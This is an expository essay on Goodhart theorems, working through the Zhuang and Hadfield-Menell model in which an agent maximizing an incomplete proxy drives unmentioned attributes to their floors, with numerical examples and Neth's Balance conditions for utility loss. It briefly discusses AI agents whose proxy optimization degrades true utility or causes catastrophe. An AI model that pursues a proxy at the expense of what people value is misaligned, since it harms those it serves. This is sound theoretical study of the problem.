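# Extreme attribute values and catastrophic utility loss in Goodhart theorems

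## The model: an objective that leaves out some of what matters

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart's original version, in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, was the narrower statistical point that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Other writers have since applied the phrase to education, medicine and machine learning. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, suspect that the term has become ambiguous, and they sort the cases by mechanism. Selecting for a high score also selects for the noise in the score. Pushing a score unusually high can lead to a region where it no longer tracks the goal. Intervening on a score can break the causal link that made it informative. Other people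 with their own goals can also game the score.

All of these cases involve a proxy, something that people maximize in place of what they care about. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) asks when maximizing a proxy does harm. Neth's everyday examples are step counts for health, test scores for education, and GDP for welfare. Each proxy leaves out part of what matters, but that alone doesn't make it bad to use, since the real goal may be too complicated to measure.

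Some theorems show that, under certain assumptions, an optimizer whose objective leaves out some of what matters will drive the omitted things as low as they can go. This alone does not prove that the outcome is catastrophic. In a remark that Neth quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that an optimizer with an incomplete objective "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, the solution "may", not must, "be highly undesirable".

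*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalizes Goodhart's law with the result that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy reward will bring about catastrophe unless an astronomical number of bits went into specifying the reward. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that Goodhart mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful, and that the effect depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment. The two papers differ in emphasis but are compatible, because the first result holds only within its own model. To know what a Goodhart theorem establishes, a reader has to look at its assumptions.

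### The parts of the model

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell 2021), a NeurIPS 2020 paper, introduces the model in which the question is easiest to study. In the model, a "human" wants the world to go a certain way and a "robot" does the work. These terms stand for any designer and any AI agent. Neth points out that the mathematics doesn't depend on the agent being an AI. The model applies equally well to a university department that maximizes its publication count.

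The model represents a state of the world as a list of L real numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L). Each number is the value of one attribute, a feature of the world that matters to the person whose goals are at stake. An attribute might be one person's well-being or the total amount of beauty. Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ, the lowest value it can take.

A state s is feasible when its cost C(s) ≤ 0 and no attribute lies below its floor. By assumption, the cost function C is continuous, so small changes in the state make small changes in cost, and C rises whenever any single attribute rises. Once C(s) reaches 0, raising one attribute therefore means lowering another. The cost limit caps how high the attributes can go together, but only the floors limit how far an attribute can fall, because lowering an attribute always lowers the cost.

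True utility, U, assigns a number to every state, including infeasible ones, based on how good the state is by the standards of the person in question. By assumption, U is also continuous and increases with every attribute, other things equal. It can otherwise be arbitrarily complicated, and Neth notes that it can represent moral, aesthetic or prudential value.

The optimizer has access only to a proxy for U, which is a function of J of the L attributes, where J < L. The attributes that the proxy ignores are called unmentioned attributes. In the paper's main results, the proxy is continuous and increases with each attribute it depends on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that attributes are left out because engineering and cognitive limits make it intractable to list everything people value. Neth says that the proxy includes the attributes that are easy to measure and leaves out those that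 are hard or impossible to measure.

Neth calls this kind of proxy a subset proxy. A proxy could also depend on all the right attributes but combine them too simply, for example as x + y when the true utility is a weighted sum. Or it could track a different attribute that correlates with the one that matters. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar model, partly to cover proxies that depend on every attribute.

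The last part is the optimization path. The world begins in a feasible state s⁽⁰⁾ and moves continuously. At time t it has reached

s⁽ᵗ⁾ = s⁽⁰⁾ + ∫₀ᵗ f(u) du,

where f(u) is the rate at which each attribute is changing at time u. Every state on the path has to be feasible, and the proxy has to approach its highest feasible value as time goes on. (If the proxy can grow without limit, the path has to take it arbitrarily high.) A feasible state at which the proxy is as high as it can be is a proxy optimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the optimizer as a black box beyond this, with no assumption about its route and none about its speed. So the model can tell us where optimization ends up, and very little about what happens next week.

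U, C and the proxy are fixed functions, and the model involves no probability. It therefore differs somewhat from the Goodhart effects described by Manheim and Garrabrant, who define such an effect as the collapse of a statistical relationship between proxy and goal. In this model, the proxy and the goal are two functions that may or may not be high at the same state, with no statistical relationship to collapse.

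Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the set-up with a system that ranks online content. The four attributes are ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum, and C is the sum of their squares minus 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. In their plot, true utility rises at first, levels off and then drops. If the proxy is the plain sum of its two attributes and all the floors are at 0, the end point works out to 7.07 each for revenue and engagement quality, 0 each for diversity and well-being, and 14.14 for true utility. The best feasible state has all four attributes at 5 and true utility at 20.

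This C, though, rises with each attribute only from 0 upward, because the square of a negative number grows as the number falls. If the floors are below 0, the example violates the model's assumption that C rises with each attribute. The optimizer would then leave diversity and well-being at 0, where they add least to C, instead of taking them down to their floors.

The assumptions that C, U and the proxy rise with every attribute matter a great deal, though they seem mild. One referee, in the reviews NeurIPS published of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), wrote that these assumptions "are doing a lot of work" and that a cursory reader could easily infer "that more is happening than really is".

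### Monotone, bounded, concave

Most of the model's results depend on three properties of functions, each with a simple definition for a function f of one variable.

In this model, a function is monotone if it is strictly increasing, meaning that f(a) > f(b) whenever a > b. For a function of several attributes, this means that raising any one of them while holding the others fixed raises the output.

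A function f is bounded below if there is a number m such that f(a) ≥ m for every a, and bounded above if there is a number M such that f(a) ≤ M for every a. A strictly increasing function can still be bounded, in which case it approaches its bounds but never reaches them.

A function is concave when its value at a mixture of two inputs is at least the same mixture of its two values. In symbols, for any a and b and any weight w between 0 and 1,

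f(wa + (1 − w)b) ≥ w·f(a) + (1 − w)·f(b).

For an increasing function, concavity means diminishing returns, so each further unit adds no more than the one before it. A straight line also counts as concave, since each unit adds the same amount. If the inequality is reversed, the function is convex, which suits a cost that rises more steeply as it grows.

These properties combine in various ways:

| f(x) | strictly increasing | bounded below | bounded above | concave |
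|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | yes | no | no | yes |
| 2^x | yes | yes, by 0 | no | no |
| −2^(−x) | yes | no | yes, by 0 | yes |
| 1/(1 + e^(−x)) | yes | yes, by 0 | yes, by 1 | no |

The last function is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that bends upward for negative x and flattens out for positive x.

The basic model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell requires only one of these properties, strict increase. It does not require U to be bounded above or below. They assume concavity of U and convexity of C only later in the paper, when they turn to remedies.

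The word "bounded" can also be confusing, because it can apply to an attribute or to utility. A floor on an attribute limits how far the world can change in one respect, while a lower bound on U limits how bad things can get overall, and one can hold without the other. If U were 2^x and the attribute x had no floor, x could fall forever while utility never went below 0.

### Two attributes, one of them in the proxy

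Two attributes are enough to see the model at work, and Neth supplies a handy case. Let x be the amount of happiness in the world and y the amount of beauty. True utility is U = x + y. A state is feasible when

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20,

with both floors at 0. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone, and y is the unmentioned attribute.

The cost function is C = 2^x + 2^y − 20. Unlike a sum of squares, it rises with each attribute even below 0, so moving the floors doesn't break the assumptions. U is linear and C is convex, a form the NeurIPS referee also wanted for clarity.

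To find the best feasible state, let a = 2^x and b = 2^y. The constraint becomes a + b ≤ 20. Since U = x + y = log₂(ab), maximizing U means maximizing ab. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so a = b = 10. That gives x = y = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 and U ≈ 6.64.

To make x as high as possible, the optimizer lowers y to its minimum of 0, which still uses 2^0 = 1 unit of the budget. The remaining 19 units go to x, which reaches log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25. True utility at this proxy optimum is 4.25 + 0 = 4.25.

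Suppose the world starts at x = y = 3, which costs 16 of the 20 available units. The optimizer can raise x to about 3.58 without touching y, and true utility rises with it, from 6 to 6.58. At that point the budget runs out, and any further gain in x has to come at the expense of y. The states along the edge of the feasible region show the terms of the exchange:

| y | highest feasible x | U = x + y |
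|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Reducing y from 3 to 2 raises x by about 0.42, but reducing it from 1 to 0 raises x by less than 0.08. Someone who cared about both attributes would have stopped long before that last step. An optimizer that counts only x keeps going, because even a small gain in x improves its objective, which leaves out the lost beauty.

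### Two claims about where the optimizer ends up

One can say two things about a proxy optimum, and they are easy to run together:

- The unmentioned attribute ends at its floor.
- True utility ends catastrophically low.

The first claim is about one entry in the list of numbers that makes up a state. The second is about U, which depends on the whole list, including the entries that the optimizer has been raising, and it also needs a standard for what counts as catastrophic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the first claim in a short theorem about minimisation. They need a separate theorem for unlimited losses of true utility, with further conditions on U, C and the floors. The Alignment Newsletter also separates the two claims in its summary of their paper, where omitted attributes go to their minimum but four more conditions are needed for the result to be worse than not using the AI system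 at all.

In Neth's example the first claim is true, since beauty, y, ends at its minimum of 0. The second is hard to defend. The worst feasible state is x = y = 0, where U = 0, and the best has U = 6.64. The proxy optimum has U = 4.25, about 64 per cent of the way from worst to best. Cross and colleagues reserve the unqualified word "catastrophic" for a proxy whose optimization reduces expected true value to the lowest level that any state allows. Maximizing x in this example leaves U far above that level.

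## Extreme values: what the minimisation theorem proves

The claim that unmentioned attributes end at their floors is Theorem 1 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Take any proxy that is continuous, depends on fewer than all L attributes, and strictly increases with each attribute it depends on. If the path s⁽ᵗ⁾ converges to some state s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every unmentioned attribute k.

A path converges when each attribute gets arbitrarily close to a fixed value and stays that close. The theorem covers every unmentioned attribute, however many there are. If there are a thousand attributes and the proxy depends on only one, the other 999 end at their floors, and if the proxy depends on 999, the remaining one still ends at its floor.

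In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah explains the result by saying that the system takes whatever resources were going towards the forgotten attribute and uses them elsewhere, an idea the proof makes precise.

### The exchange argument

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the theorem in a few lines, and Neth fills in the details in an appendix. The argument is by contradiction.

1. Suppose the path converges to s*, and some unmentioned attribute k is still above its floor there.
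2. Lower k by a small amount ε, small enough that k stays above its floor. C rises with every attribute, so lowering k makes the cost fall. C was at most 0 before, so now it is strictly below 0, and there is some slack in the budget.
3. The proxy does not depend on k, so its value is the same as before.
4. Now raise some attribute j that the proxy does depend on, by a small amount δ. C is continuous, so a small enough δ fits within the slack. The new state, which differs from s* only in k and j, is feasible.
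5. The proxy strictly increases with j, so it is higher at the new state than at s*.
6. By assumption, though, the proxy approaches its highest feasible value along the path. Since the proxy is continuous, it must take that highest value at s*. Step 5 found a feasible state where it is higher still, which is a contradiction. So k must be at its floor.

The running example of happiness x and beauty y, with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and x as the proxy, shows how large these steps are. Suppose the optimizer has used up the budget at x = 3.58 and y = 3. Lowering y to 2.9 frees about 0.54 units of the budget, enough to raise x to about 3.65. Lowering y from 0.1 to 0 raises x by only about 0.005, which is enough because the proof just requires a positive gain.

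In a plain-language summary of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, one of the paper's NeurIPS referees wrote that if moving in one direction always increases the utility available from moving in other directions, an optimal agent will go as far as it can in that direction. "Utility" here must mean the agent's own utility, which in this model is the proxy.

### What the proof uses

The proof uses both assumptions about cost. Because C strictly increases, reducing k always creates some slack, and because C is continuous, the optimizer can use that slack in arbitrarily small amounts. If x could be increased only in large, high-cost steps, a little slack might not be enough to increase it, and the optimizer would have no reason to change y.

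The theorem also assumes convergence, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that proxy optimization may not converge to a finite state. For example, the cost function C = −2^(−x) − 2^(−y) is continuous and rises with both attributes, but it never reaches 0, so every state above the floors is feasible. The proxy x can then grow without bound, and y can grow with it. No state is a proxy optimum, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply.

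According to Neth, a proxy optimum is guaranteed to exist because the cost limit and the floors together make the set of feasible states closed and bounded. The example above shows that this also requires assuming that raising attributes eventually exhausts the budget. That assumption is natural for a world with limited resources, and the standing example satisfies it.

A path can also fail to converge because the proxy has many optima, but this matters less. Suppose the proxy is x + z, a state is feasible when x + z + y ≤ 10, and all floors are 0. Every split of 10 between x and z gives the same proxy value, so the optimizer could drift from one split to another forever, but y still approaches 0. The exchange argument works at any proxy optimum, whether or not the path converges to it. So if the set of feasible states is closed and bounded, and the proxy tends to its maximum, the unmentioned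 attributes still approach their floors.

The more demanding assumption is that the proxy reaches its maximum. In the standing example, an optimizer that stops at x = 4 has achieved 94 per cent of the highest feasible x, but y can still be as high as 2, far above its minimum. The model also doesn't specify how fast the optimizer works. Neth quotes Keynes's line that "in the long run we are all dead" and concludes that the most one could show on this basis is that proxy optimization is bad in the long run.

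### What the proof leaves out

None of the proof's six steps uses the true utility U or the model's assumptions about it. The theorem would therefore still hold if one replaced U with any other function or removed it from the model.

Neth uses this gap to cover proxies that track the wrong attribute altogether. Suppose true utility is x alone, but the proxy is y because someone believes that x and y go together. Theorem 1 still applies, with x as the unmentioned attribute, so x, and therefore true utility, ends at its minimum. Neth suggests that this helps explain why correlations between a proxy and a goal disappear under optimization pressure.

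Minimising an attribute can also be good. Let y be the number of hours a company spends in pointless meetings. These hours use up the budget, and the proxy, output, does not count them. By Theorem 1, the optimizer cuts the meetings to the minimum, which is what everyone wanted. This case falls outside the original model, where people want more of every attribute, but the proof still covers it.

The proof also does not depend on what the attributes stand for. Neth points out that each one could be the expected value of some feature of the world under a probability function. An optimizer would then drive the expected values of the unmentioned features to their minimums. But U would depend only on those expected values, while people may also care about how the features vary together.

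The converse of the theorem is false, so an attribute that ends at its floor was not necessarily left out of the proxy. Suppose the proxy is x + z, and a state is feasible when x + 2z + y ≤ 10, with all floors at 0. A unit of z adds as much to the proxy as a unit of x but uses up twice as much of the limit of 10. The optimizer therefore sets x to 10 and leaves both y, which the proxy omits, and z, which it includes, at 0.

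Judging the outcome requires a claim about U as well as Theorem 1. Neth sets out the argument in two premises: maximizing the proxy minimizes all the unmentioned attributes, and it's bad if all the unmentioned attributes are at their minimum. Together they imply that maximizing the proxy is bad. Theorem 1 supplies the first premise, but the second needs separate support. Neth writes that minimizing everything the proxy ignores "has bad vibes", but sometimes the proxy and true utility reach their maximum at the same state.

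Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also qualify their result. Directly after the proof, they write that it "is not surprising, and may not even be suboptimal," and add that converging to a finite state doesn't by itself make that state bad. They don't give an example there, but it isn't hard to find one that satisfies every assumption of their model.

### Perfect substitutes

Suppose someone has 1,000 dollars in each of two bank accounts. Let x be the change in the first balance and y the change in the second. No new money comes in, so a state is feasible when x + y ≤ 0. Neither account can go into overdraft, so both floors are −1000. The owner cares only about the total, so U = x + y. The proxy is x.

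The optimizer moves all the money from the second account into the first. This empties the second account but leaves the owner's total wealth unchanged. The end state is (1000, −1000), with y at its floor, as Theorem 1 requires. True utility, U = x + y, is 1000 − 1000 = 0, which is the highest value attainable in any feasible state.

Making the floor more extreme doesn't change this. If each account held a million dollars, the end state would be (1000000, −1000000), and U would still be 0. True utility might dip along the way, for example if the optimizer withdrew the money from the second account before paying it into the first, but the end state would be the same.

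Economists call goods like these perfect substitutes, meaning that a person will always exchange one for the other at a fixed rate. In this example the budget allows an exchange at that same rate, because giving up one dollar of y allows one more dollar of x, and a dollar of either adds the same amount to U. So the exchange in the proof always raises the proxy but does not change true utility.

With slightly different numbers, the exchange raises both the proxy and true utility. In an example from Neth, a state is feasible when x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y, so this time x is the unmentioned attribute. For each unit of x it gives up, the optimizer gains one unit of y, which is worth twice as much. If the floor of x is 0, the end state is (0, 5) and U = 10. If the floor is −1000, the end state is (−1000, 1005) and U = 1010. True utility therefore rises as the optimizer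 lowers x. Neth notes that one can maximize the proxy and true utility together in this example wherever the floors are.

### A best state with an attribute at its floor

One might suspect that these examples work only because everything in them is linear. A footnote in Neth contains a case with a curved cost function, close to the standing example. A state is feasible when

2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20,

with both floors at 0, and true utility is U = x + 2y. Again x is the unmentioned attribute and the proxy is y.

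Since 2^(x+3) is 8 times 2^x, attribute x is expensive. Even at its floor of 0 it uses 8 of the 20 units in the budget. That leaves 12 for y, which can reach log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58. By Theorem 1, an optimizer that maximizes y ends there, at (0, 3.58), where U ≈ 7.17. Raising x from its floor along the edge of the feasible region gives the following:

| x | highest feasible y | U = x + 2y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.58 | 7.17 |
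| 0.5 | 3.12 | 6.74 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

True utility, U, is highest in the first row, so someone who maximized U directly would pick the same state as the optimizer whose objective omits x.

A small move away from the floor leaves the person worse off. Near (0, 3.58), raising x by 0.01 means lowering y by roughly 0.0067. The person gains 0.01 from x and loses twice 0.0067, or about 0.013, from y. The exchange gets worse as x rises, because each further 0.01 of x requires a larger reduction in y.

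The person in this example cares about x, since U strictly increases with it. But at any feasible level, more x isn't worth what they would have to give up to get it. Similarly, a household that likes both bread and truffles may sensibly buy no truffles. Economists call such an optimum a corner solution because it lies where the edge of the budget meets the lower limit on one of the goods.

The bank accounts example and this case are harmless for different reasons. With the accounts, every way of dividing the money is equally good, and the optimizer picks an extreme one. Here (0, 3.58) is the single best state, so any state with x above its floor would be worse.

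The exact match depends on where the floor is. If the floor of x were −1, the best state would have x at about −0.26 and U at about 7.21. The proxy optimum would be (−1, 4), with U = 7, so maximizing the proxy would leave the person slightly worse off than in the best state.

### Position and value

All of these end states lie at extreme positions in the feasible set, and the same position can have very different values under different utility functions.

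The standing example makes this easy to check. Its proxy optimum is (4.25, 0), and since the proof never mentions U, it stays there whatever the person's true utility is. Here are three candidates, all of them linear and strictly increasing in both attributes:

| True utility | best feasible state | U at the best state | U at the proxy optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20x + y | (4.25, 0) | 84.96 | 84.96 |
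| x + y | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 | 4.25 |
| x + 20y | (0, 4.25) | 84.96 | 4.25 |

The worst feasible state is (0, 0) in every row, with U = 0. So the proxy optimum is the best possible outcome for the first person, 64 per cent of the way from worst to best for the second, and 5 per cent for the third, yet Theorem 1 applies identically to all three.

The number attached to a floor doesn't measure harm either, because it depends on the scale used for the attribute. If the owner of the bank accounts counts in thousands of dollars, the end state is (1, −1) instead of (1000, −1000), but the owner's situation is the same. One can restate any attribute on a different increasing scale and adjust the floor, C, U and the proxy to match. The theorem holds on every such scale, including those on which an apparently enormous fall becomes a small one.

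An attribute can reach its extreme without falling far, because its minimum may be close to its starting value. Suppose that in the standing example, with U = x + y, the minimum of y were 2.9 instead of 0. Starting from (3, 3), where U = 6, an optimizer that maximizes x would end at about (3.65, 2.9). Attribute y would be at its minimum after falling by 0.1, and true utility would have risen to 6.55, just short of the best attainable 6.64.

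A theorem about catastrophe has to refer to U explicitly. Cross and colleagues do this for proxies that depend on every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. Their condition for a catastrophic proxy of this kind to exist is that U is at or below the catastrophic level at some state on the Pareto frontier. A state is on this frontier if every available state that is better in one attribute is worse in another.

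## Utility loss: measured from the best state and from the present state

Calling a proxy optimum bad means comparing its true utility with some standard. Different standards give four claims of rising strength:

- The end state is not the best feasible state.
- The end state is worse than the starting state.
- The end state falls below a fixed level that the person regards as acceptable.
- The end state can be arbitrarily bad, given low enough floors.

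An end state worse than the starting state can't be the best feasible state, because the starting state is also feasible. If the world began at or above the acceptable level, an end state below that level is also worse than the starting state. If low enough floors can bring true utility below any given level, they can bring it below whichever level the person chose.

Cross and colleagues define catastrophe by a threshold, and the main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concerns arbitrarily large losses. The two weaker claims require less, since each only compares the end state with one other state, either the best state or the present one.

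### Ideal and actual proxy loss

Neth defines a measure for each comparison. Writing s* for the proxy optimum and s⁽⁰⁾ for the starting state,

ideal proxy loss = max U(s) − U(s*), with the maximum taken over all feasible states,

actual proxy loss = U(s⁽⁰⁾) − U(s*).

Ideal proxy loss is the utility the person forgoes by maximizing the proxy instead of true utility, and it is never negative. Actual proxy loss is the utility they give up by maximizing the proxy instead of keeping the present state, and it is negative when the optimizer has made them better off.

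In the standing example, where U = x + y and the proxy is x, the best feasible state has U = 6.64 and the proxy optimum (4.25, 0) has U = 4.25, so ideal proxy loss is 2.40 (computed before rounding). Actual proxy loss depends on where the world begins:

| starting state | U at the start | U at the proxy optimum | actual proxy loss | ideal proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4.25 | −4.25 | 2.40 |
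| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | −0.25 | 2.40 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 1.75 | 2.40 |
| (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

Neth discusses the starting points (2, 2) and (3, 3). From both, the optimizer drives y to its floor of 0 and ends in the same state. The person who began at (2, 2) is slightly better off, while the person who began at (3, 3) has lost more than a quarter of their utility. The extreme value of y can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both cases.

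The two losses always differ by max U − U(s⁽⁰⁾), the utility gap between the best state and the starting state. This gap is 2.64 for a start at (2, 2) and 0.64 for a start at (3, 3). With this crude proxy, the person breaks even if the starting state is on the line x + y = 4.25 and ends up better off if it is below the line. About 58 per cent of the feasible region, by area, is below the line.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write in a caption that giving the robot a single fixed proxy "reliably leads to the human actor losing utility, compared to the initial state". With the current floors, the start at (2, 2) is a counterexample. Neth objects that their theorem guarantees such a loss only if the floor of some unmentioned attribute is low enough. Here, lowering the floor of y slightly, to −0.3, would be enough. The optimizer would then end at (4.26, −0.3), where U = 3.96, slightly less than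 the person's initial 4.

Both losses compare only endpoints, but Neth's first description of proxy failure, in which true utility eventually falls as the proxy rises, also depends on the route between them. Starting from (2, 2), an optimizer might first raise x to 4, which increases true utility to 6, and then trade y for more x until true utility drops to 4.25. Another optimizer might move in a straight line from (2, 2) to (4.25, 0), in which case true utility rises steadily from 4 to 4.25. The model doesn't specify the route, so it often doesn't determine whether true utility falls along the way.

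The route does affect when a loss appears. On the route from (3, 3) traced earlier, which follows the edge of the feasible region once the budget runs out, true utility returns to 6 at (4, 2). The person is worse off than at the start only beyond that point, so the entire net loss of 1.75 comes from the last quarter of a unit of x.

### What the two losses are for

Neth introduces ideal proxy loss to help decide whether a better objective is worth pursuing. Suppose that finding out what true utility is, and maximizing it, uses up c units of utility. In the running example, this yields 6.64 − c, while maximizing the proxy yields 4.25, so pursuing true utility is better whenever c is less than the ideal loss of 2.40.

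Leaving the world alone is a third option, though, and accounting for it requires actual proxy loss. Someone at (3, 3) already has a utility of 6. If c is 1, maximizing true utility yields 5.64, which is better than the proxy's 4.25 but worse than doing nothing. For this person, maximizing true utility is better than doing nothing only if c is below 0.64. Someone at (2, 2) has a utility of 4, so for them the proxy is the best of the three options once c exceeds 2.40.

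The two losses can also give opposite impressions of the same outcome. The person from the earlier comparison, whose true utility is U = x + 20y, might start at (1, 0.1), where U = 3. The proxy optimum gives them 4.25, a gain of 1.25 over their starting state. The best feasible state would have given them 84.96, so the ideal proxy loss is about 80.7. Whether this outcome counts as harm depends on whether they could have reached the better state by some other means.

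Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure one of their remedies from the starting state. They suppose that the optimizer keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, and that the proxy is true utility, U, with those attributes fixed at those values. The proxy then equals U at every state the optimizer can reach, so raising the proxy raises U by the same amount. From (3, 3) the optimizer stops at (3.58, 3), where U = 6.58, and from (2, 2) it stops at (4, 2), where U = 6. Actual proxy loss is negative in both cases. Ideal proxy loss stays positive, and they acknowledge that a guaranteed gain over the initial state implies nothing about its size.

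### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

When does each loss have to be positive? Neth proposes a condition for each:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that maximizes true utility, some unmentioned attribute is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: some unmentioned attribute k is above its floor in the starting state, and every feasible state with k at its floor has lower true utility than the starting state.

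Every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in the proxy optimum s* (Theorem 1), and under Minimal Balance no such state maximizes true utility. U(s*) is therefore less than the maximum, so ideal proxy loss is positive.

Under Actual Balance, actual proxy loss is positive. By Theorem 1, attribute k is at its floor in the feasible state s*. Under Actual Balance, every feasible state with k at its floor is worse than the starting state, so U(s*) < U(s⁽⁰⁾). If the path converges to s*, true utility eventually falls below its starting value and stays below it, because U is continuous.

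Actual Balance also implies Minimal Balance. A best state is at least as good as the starting state, which is better than any feasible state with k at its floor, so k must be above its floor in every best state. The converse is false. When the start is (2, 2), the only best state is (3.32, 3.32), where y is above its floor, so Minimal Balance holds. But the feasible state (4.25, 0), where y is at its floor, is better than (2, 2), so Actual Balance does not hold. Actual Balance does hold when the start is (3, 3), since no feasible state with y = 0 has U above 4.25.

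Both conditions require only that the proxy omit some attribute of the right kind. If either condition holds for one proxy, it therefore also holds for any proxy that omits the same attributes and others. The conditions are harder to meet when a proxy includes more attributes.

Minimal Balance is sufficient but not necessary for a positive ideal loss. Suppose the feasible states satisfy x + z + y ≤ 10, all floors are 0, and U = x + 2z + y. The best state puts everything into z, with U = 20 and y at its floor, so Minimal Balance fails for any proxy that omits only y. But the proxy 2x + z gives x more weight than z, the reverse of U. Its optimum puts everything into x, where U = 10, half the attainable utility. The reversed weights cause this loss, not the omission of y.

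### Neth's reasons for accepting them

Neth offers an analogy for Minimal Balance in which the attributes are people negotiating over a fixed stock of resources. True utility represents the best overall settlement, and the proxy represents the best settlement for only some of the parties. Minimal Balance is then the claim that a good settlement does not leave all of the unrepresented parties with nothing. Neth thinks this is plausible and consistent with formal models of bargaining, such as John Nash's 1950 model.

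Nash's solution has this property because it selects the deal that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over what they would have without a deal, and that product is zero if any one gain is zero. With the floors as the no-deal point, Nash's rule picks (3.32, 3.32) in the standing example, which is also the best state for U = x + y. But true utility need not resemble a Nash bargain. A person with U = 20x + y does best at (4.25, 0), where y is zero, and they aren't mistaken to prefer it. Neth calls the argument heuristic, and it can't be more than that, since it supports Minimal Balance only for values that already resemble a fair settlement.

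Neth argues for Actual Balance on the grounds that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. His example is a university department that maximizes its publication count. At present, the average significance of its papers is above the minimum. The department could perhaps do better overall by publishing more papers that are each a little less significant. But if significance fell to its minimum, research success would be lower than it is now, however many papers the department published.

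Neth connects this with Chesterton's Fence, G. K. Chesterton's parable about a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road. The reformer should not remove it before learning why someone put it there. Neth suggests that there is likewise some reason for the way things are, and that people who can't measure everything that matters shouldn't change things radically.

The parable supports only a case for caution, which is a weaker claim than Actual Balance. Someone who doesn't know what a fence is for has a reason to leave it standing, but hasn't shown that every world without the fence would be worse.

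The word "balance" is also slightly misleading here. The state (2, 2) is perfectly balanced between happiness and beauty, yet Actual Balance fails there because the state uses only 8 of the 20 units in the budget. An optimizer that uses the other 12 units can add enough happiness to more than make up for the loss of all the beauty. The lopsided state (1, 4) satisfies Actual Balance because its true utility is 5. So Actual Balance requires a present state that is fairly good compared with what is feasible, and people in a poor or wasteful situation can't assume that theirs is.

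### Changes of scale, and the size of the loss

Both conditions also require little of the utility function, which counts in their favour. Neth proves that Minimal Balance still holds after any transformation of U that keeps the same best states, even one that reorders all the others. Actual Balance still holds after any strictly increasing transformation, meaning one that preserves the order of states from worse to better. Someone can therefore accept Actual Balance while doubting that there are facts about how much better one state is than another. The condition requires only an ordering of states, which Neth notes can be incomplete.

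The standing example shows what this invariance involves:

| utility scale | best state | proxy optimum | (3, 3) | (2, 2) | ideal proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 6.64 | 4.25 | 6 | 4 | 2.40 |
| 2^(x + y) | 100 | 19 | 64 | 16 | 81 |
| sigmoid of x + y | 0.9987 | 0.9859 | 0.9975 | 0.9820 | 0.013 |

The order of the four states is the same in every row, so on each scale the optimizer harms the person at (3, 3), helps the person at (2, 2), and falls short of the best state. But the sizes of the gains and losses differ widely between scales. The proxy optimum has 64 per cent of the best attainable utility on the first scale, 19 per cent on the second and almost 99 per cent on the third.

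This is why neither condition can establish a catastrophe. A premise that stays true under every increasing transformation of utility can't imply a loss of any particular size, because some such transformation shrinks that loss to almost nothing. To speak of the size of a proxy loss, Neth must also assume that utility is unique up to positive affine transformations (multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant). These multiply all utility differences by the same number, so it is at least meaningful to say that one loss is twice another.

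Even with the utility scale fixed as x + y, the conditions allow trivial losses. At the starting state (2.15, 2.15), true utility is 4.30, just above the maximum feasible with y at its floor. Actual Balance holds, and the optimizer leaves the person worse off by about 0.05. Minimal Balance allows similarly small losses. With the floor of y at 2.9, the best state still has y above its floor, and true utility at the proxy optimum is about 0.1 lower. Actual Balance guarantees harm, but the amount depends on U, C and the floors.

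### Does Actual Balance assume the conclusion?

Actual Balance requires every feasible state with k at its floor to be worse than the present one. By Theorem 1, the end state is one of these states, so the proof takes only one more step. It is therefore natural to suspect that the condition assumes the conclusion.

The suspicion is correct in the running example. Among feasible states with y at its floor, the best is the one with the most x, which is the proxy optimum. Asserting Actual Balance in this example is therefore the same as asserting that the proxy optimum is worse than the starting state.

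Actual Balance holds for an attribute k exactly when every proxy that leaves out k ends in a state worse than the present one. The proof above covers one direction. The other follows from the best possible proxy without k, which is U itself with k fixed at its floor. Maximizing this proxy leads to the best feasible state with k at its floor. If even that state is worse than the present one, then so is every other feasible state with k at its floor, and the present state can't be among them, so Actual Balance holds for k.

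The best answer, I think one should say on Neth's behalf, is about what people are in a position to judge.

Theorem 1 contains no evaluation, so a conclusion about utility loss also requires an evaluative premise. That premise can be logically strong and still be easier to assess than the conclusion. Members of the department can judge whether any number of worthless papers would be an improvement on what they do now without knowing which proxy the dean will choose or how anyone will pursue it. This single judgement about significance then counts against every proxy that leaves significance out. Theorem 1 provides the step from a judgement about states to a prediction about where a process ends.

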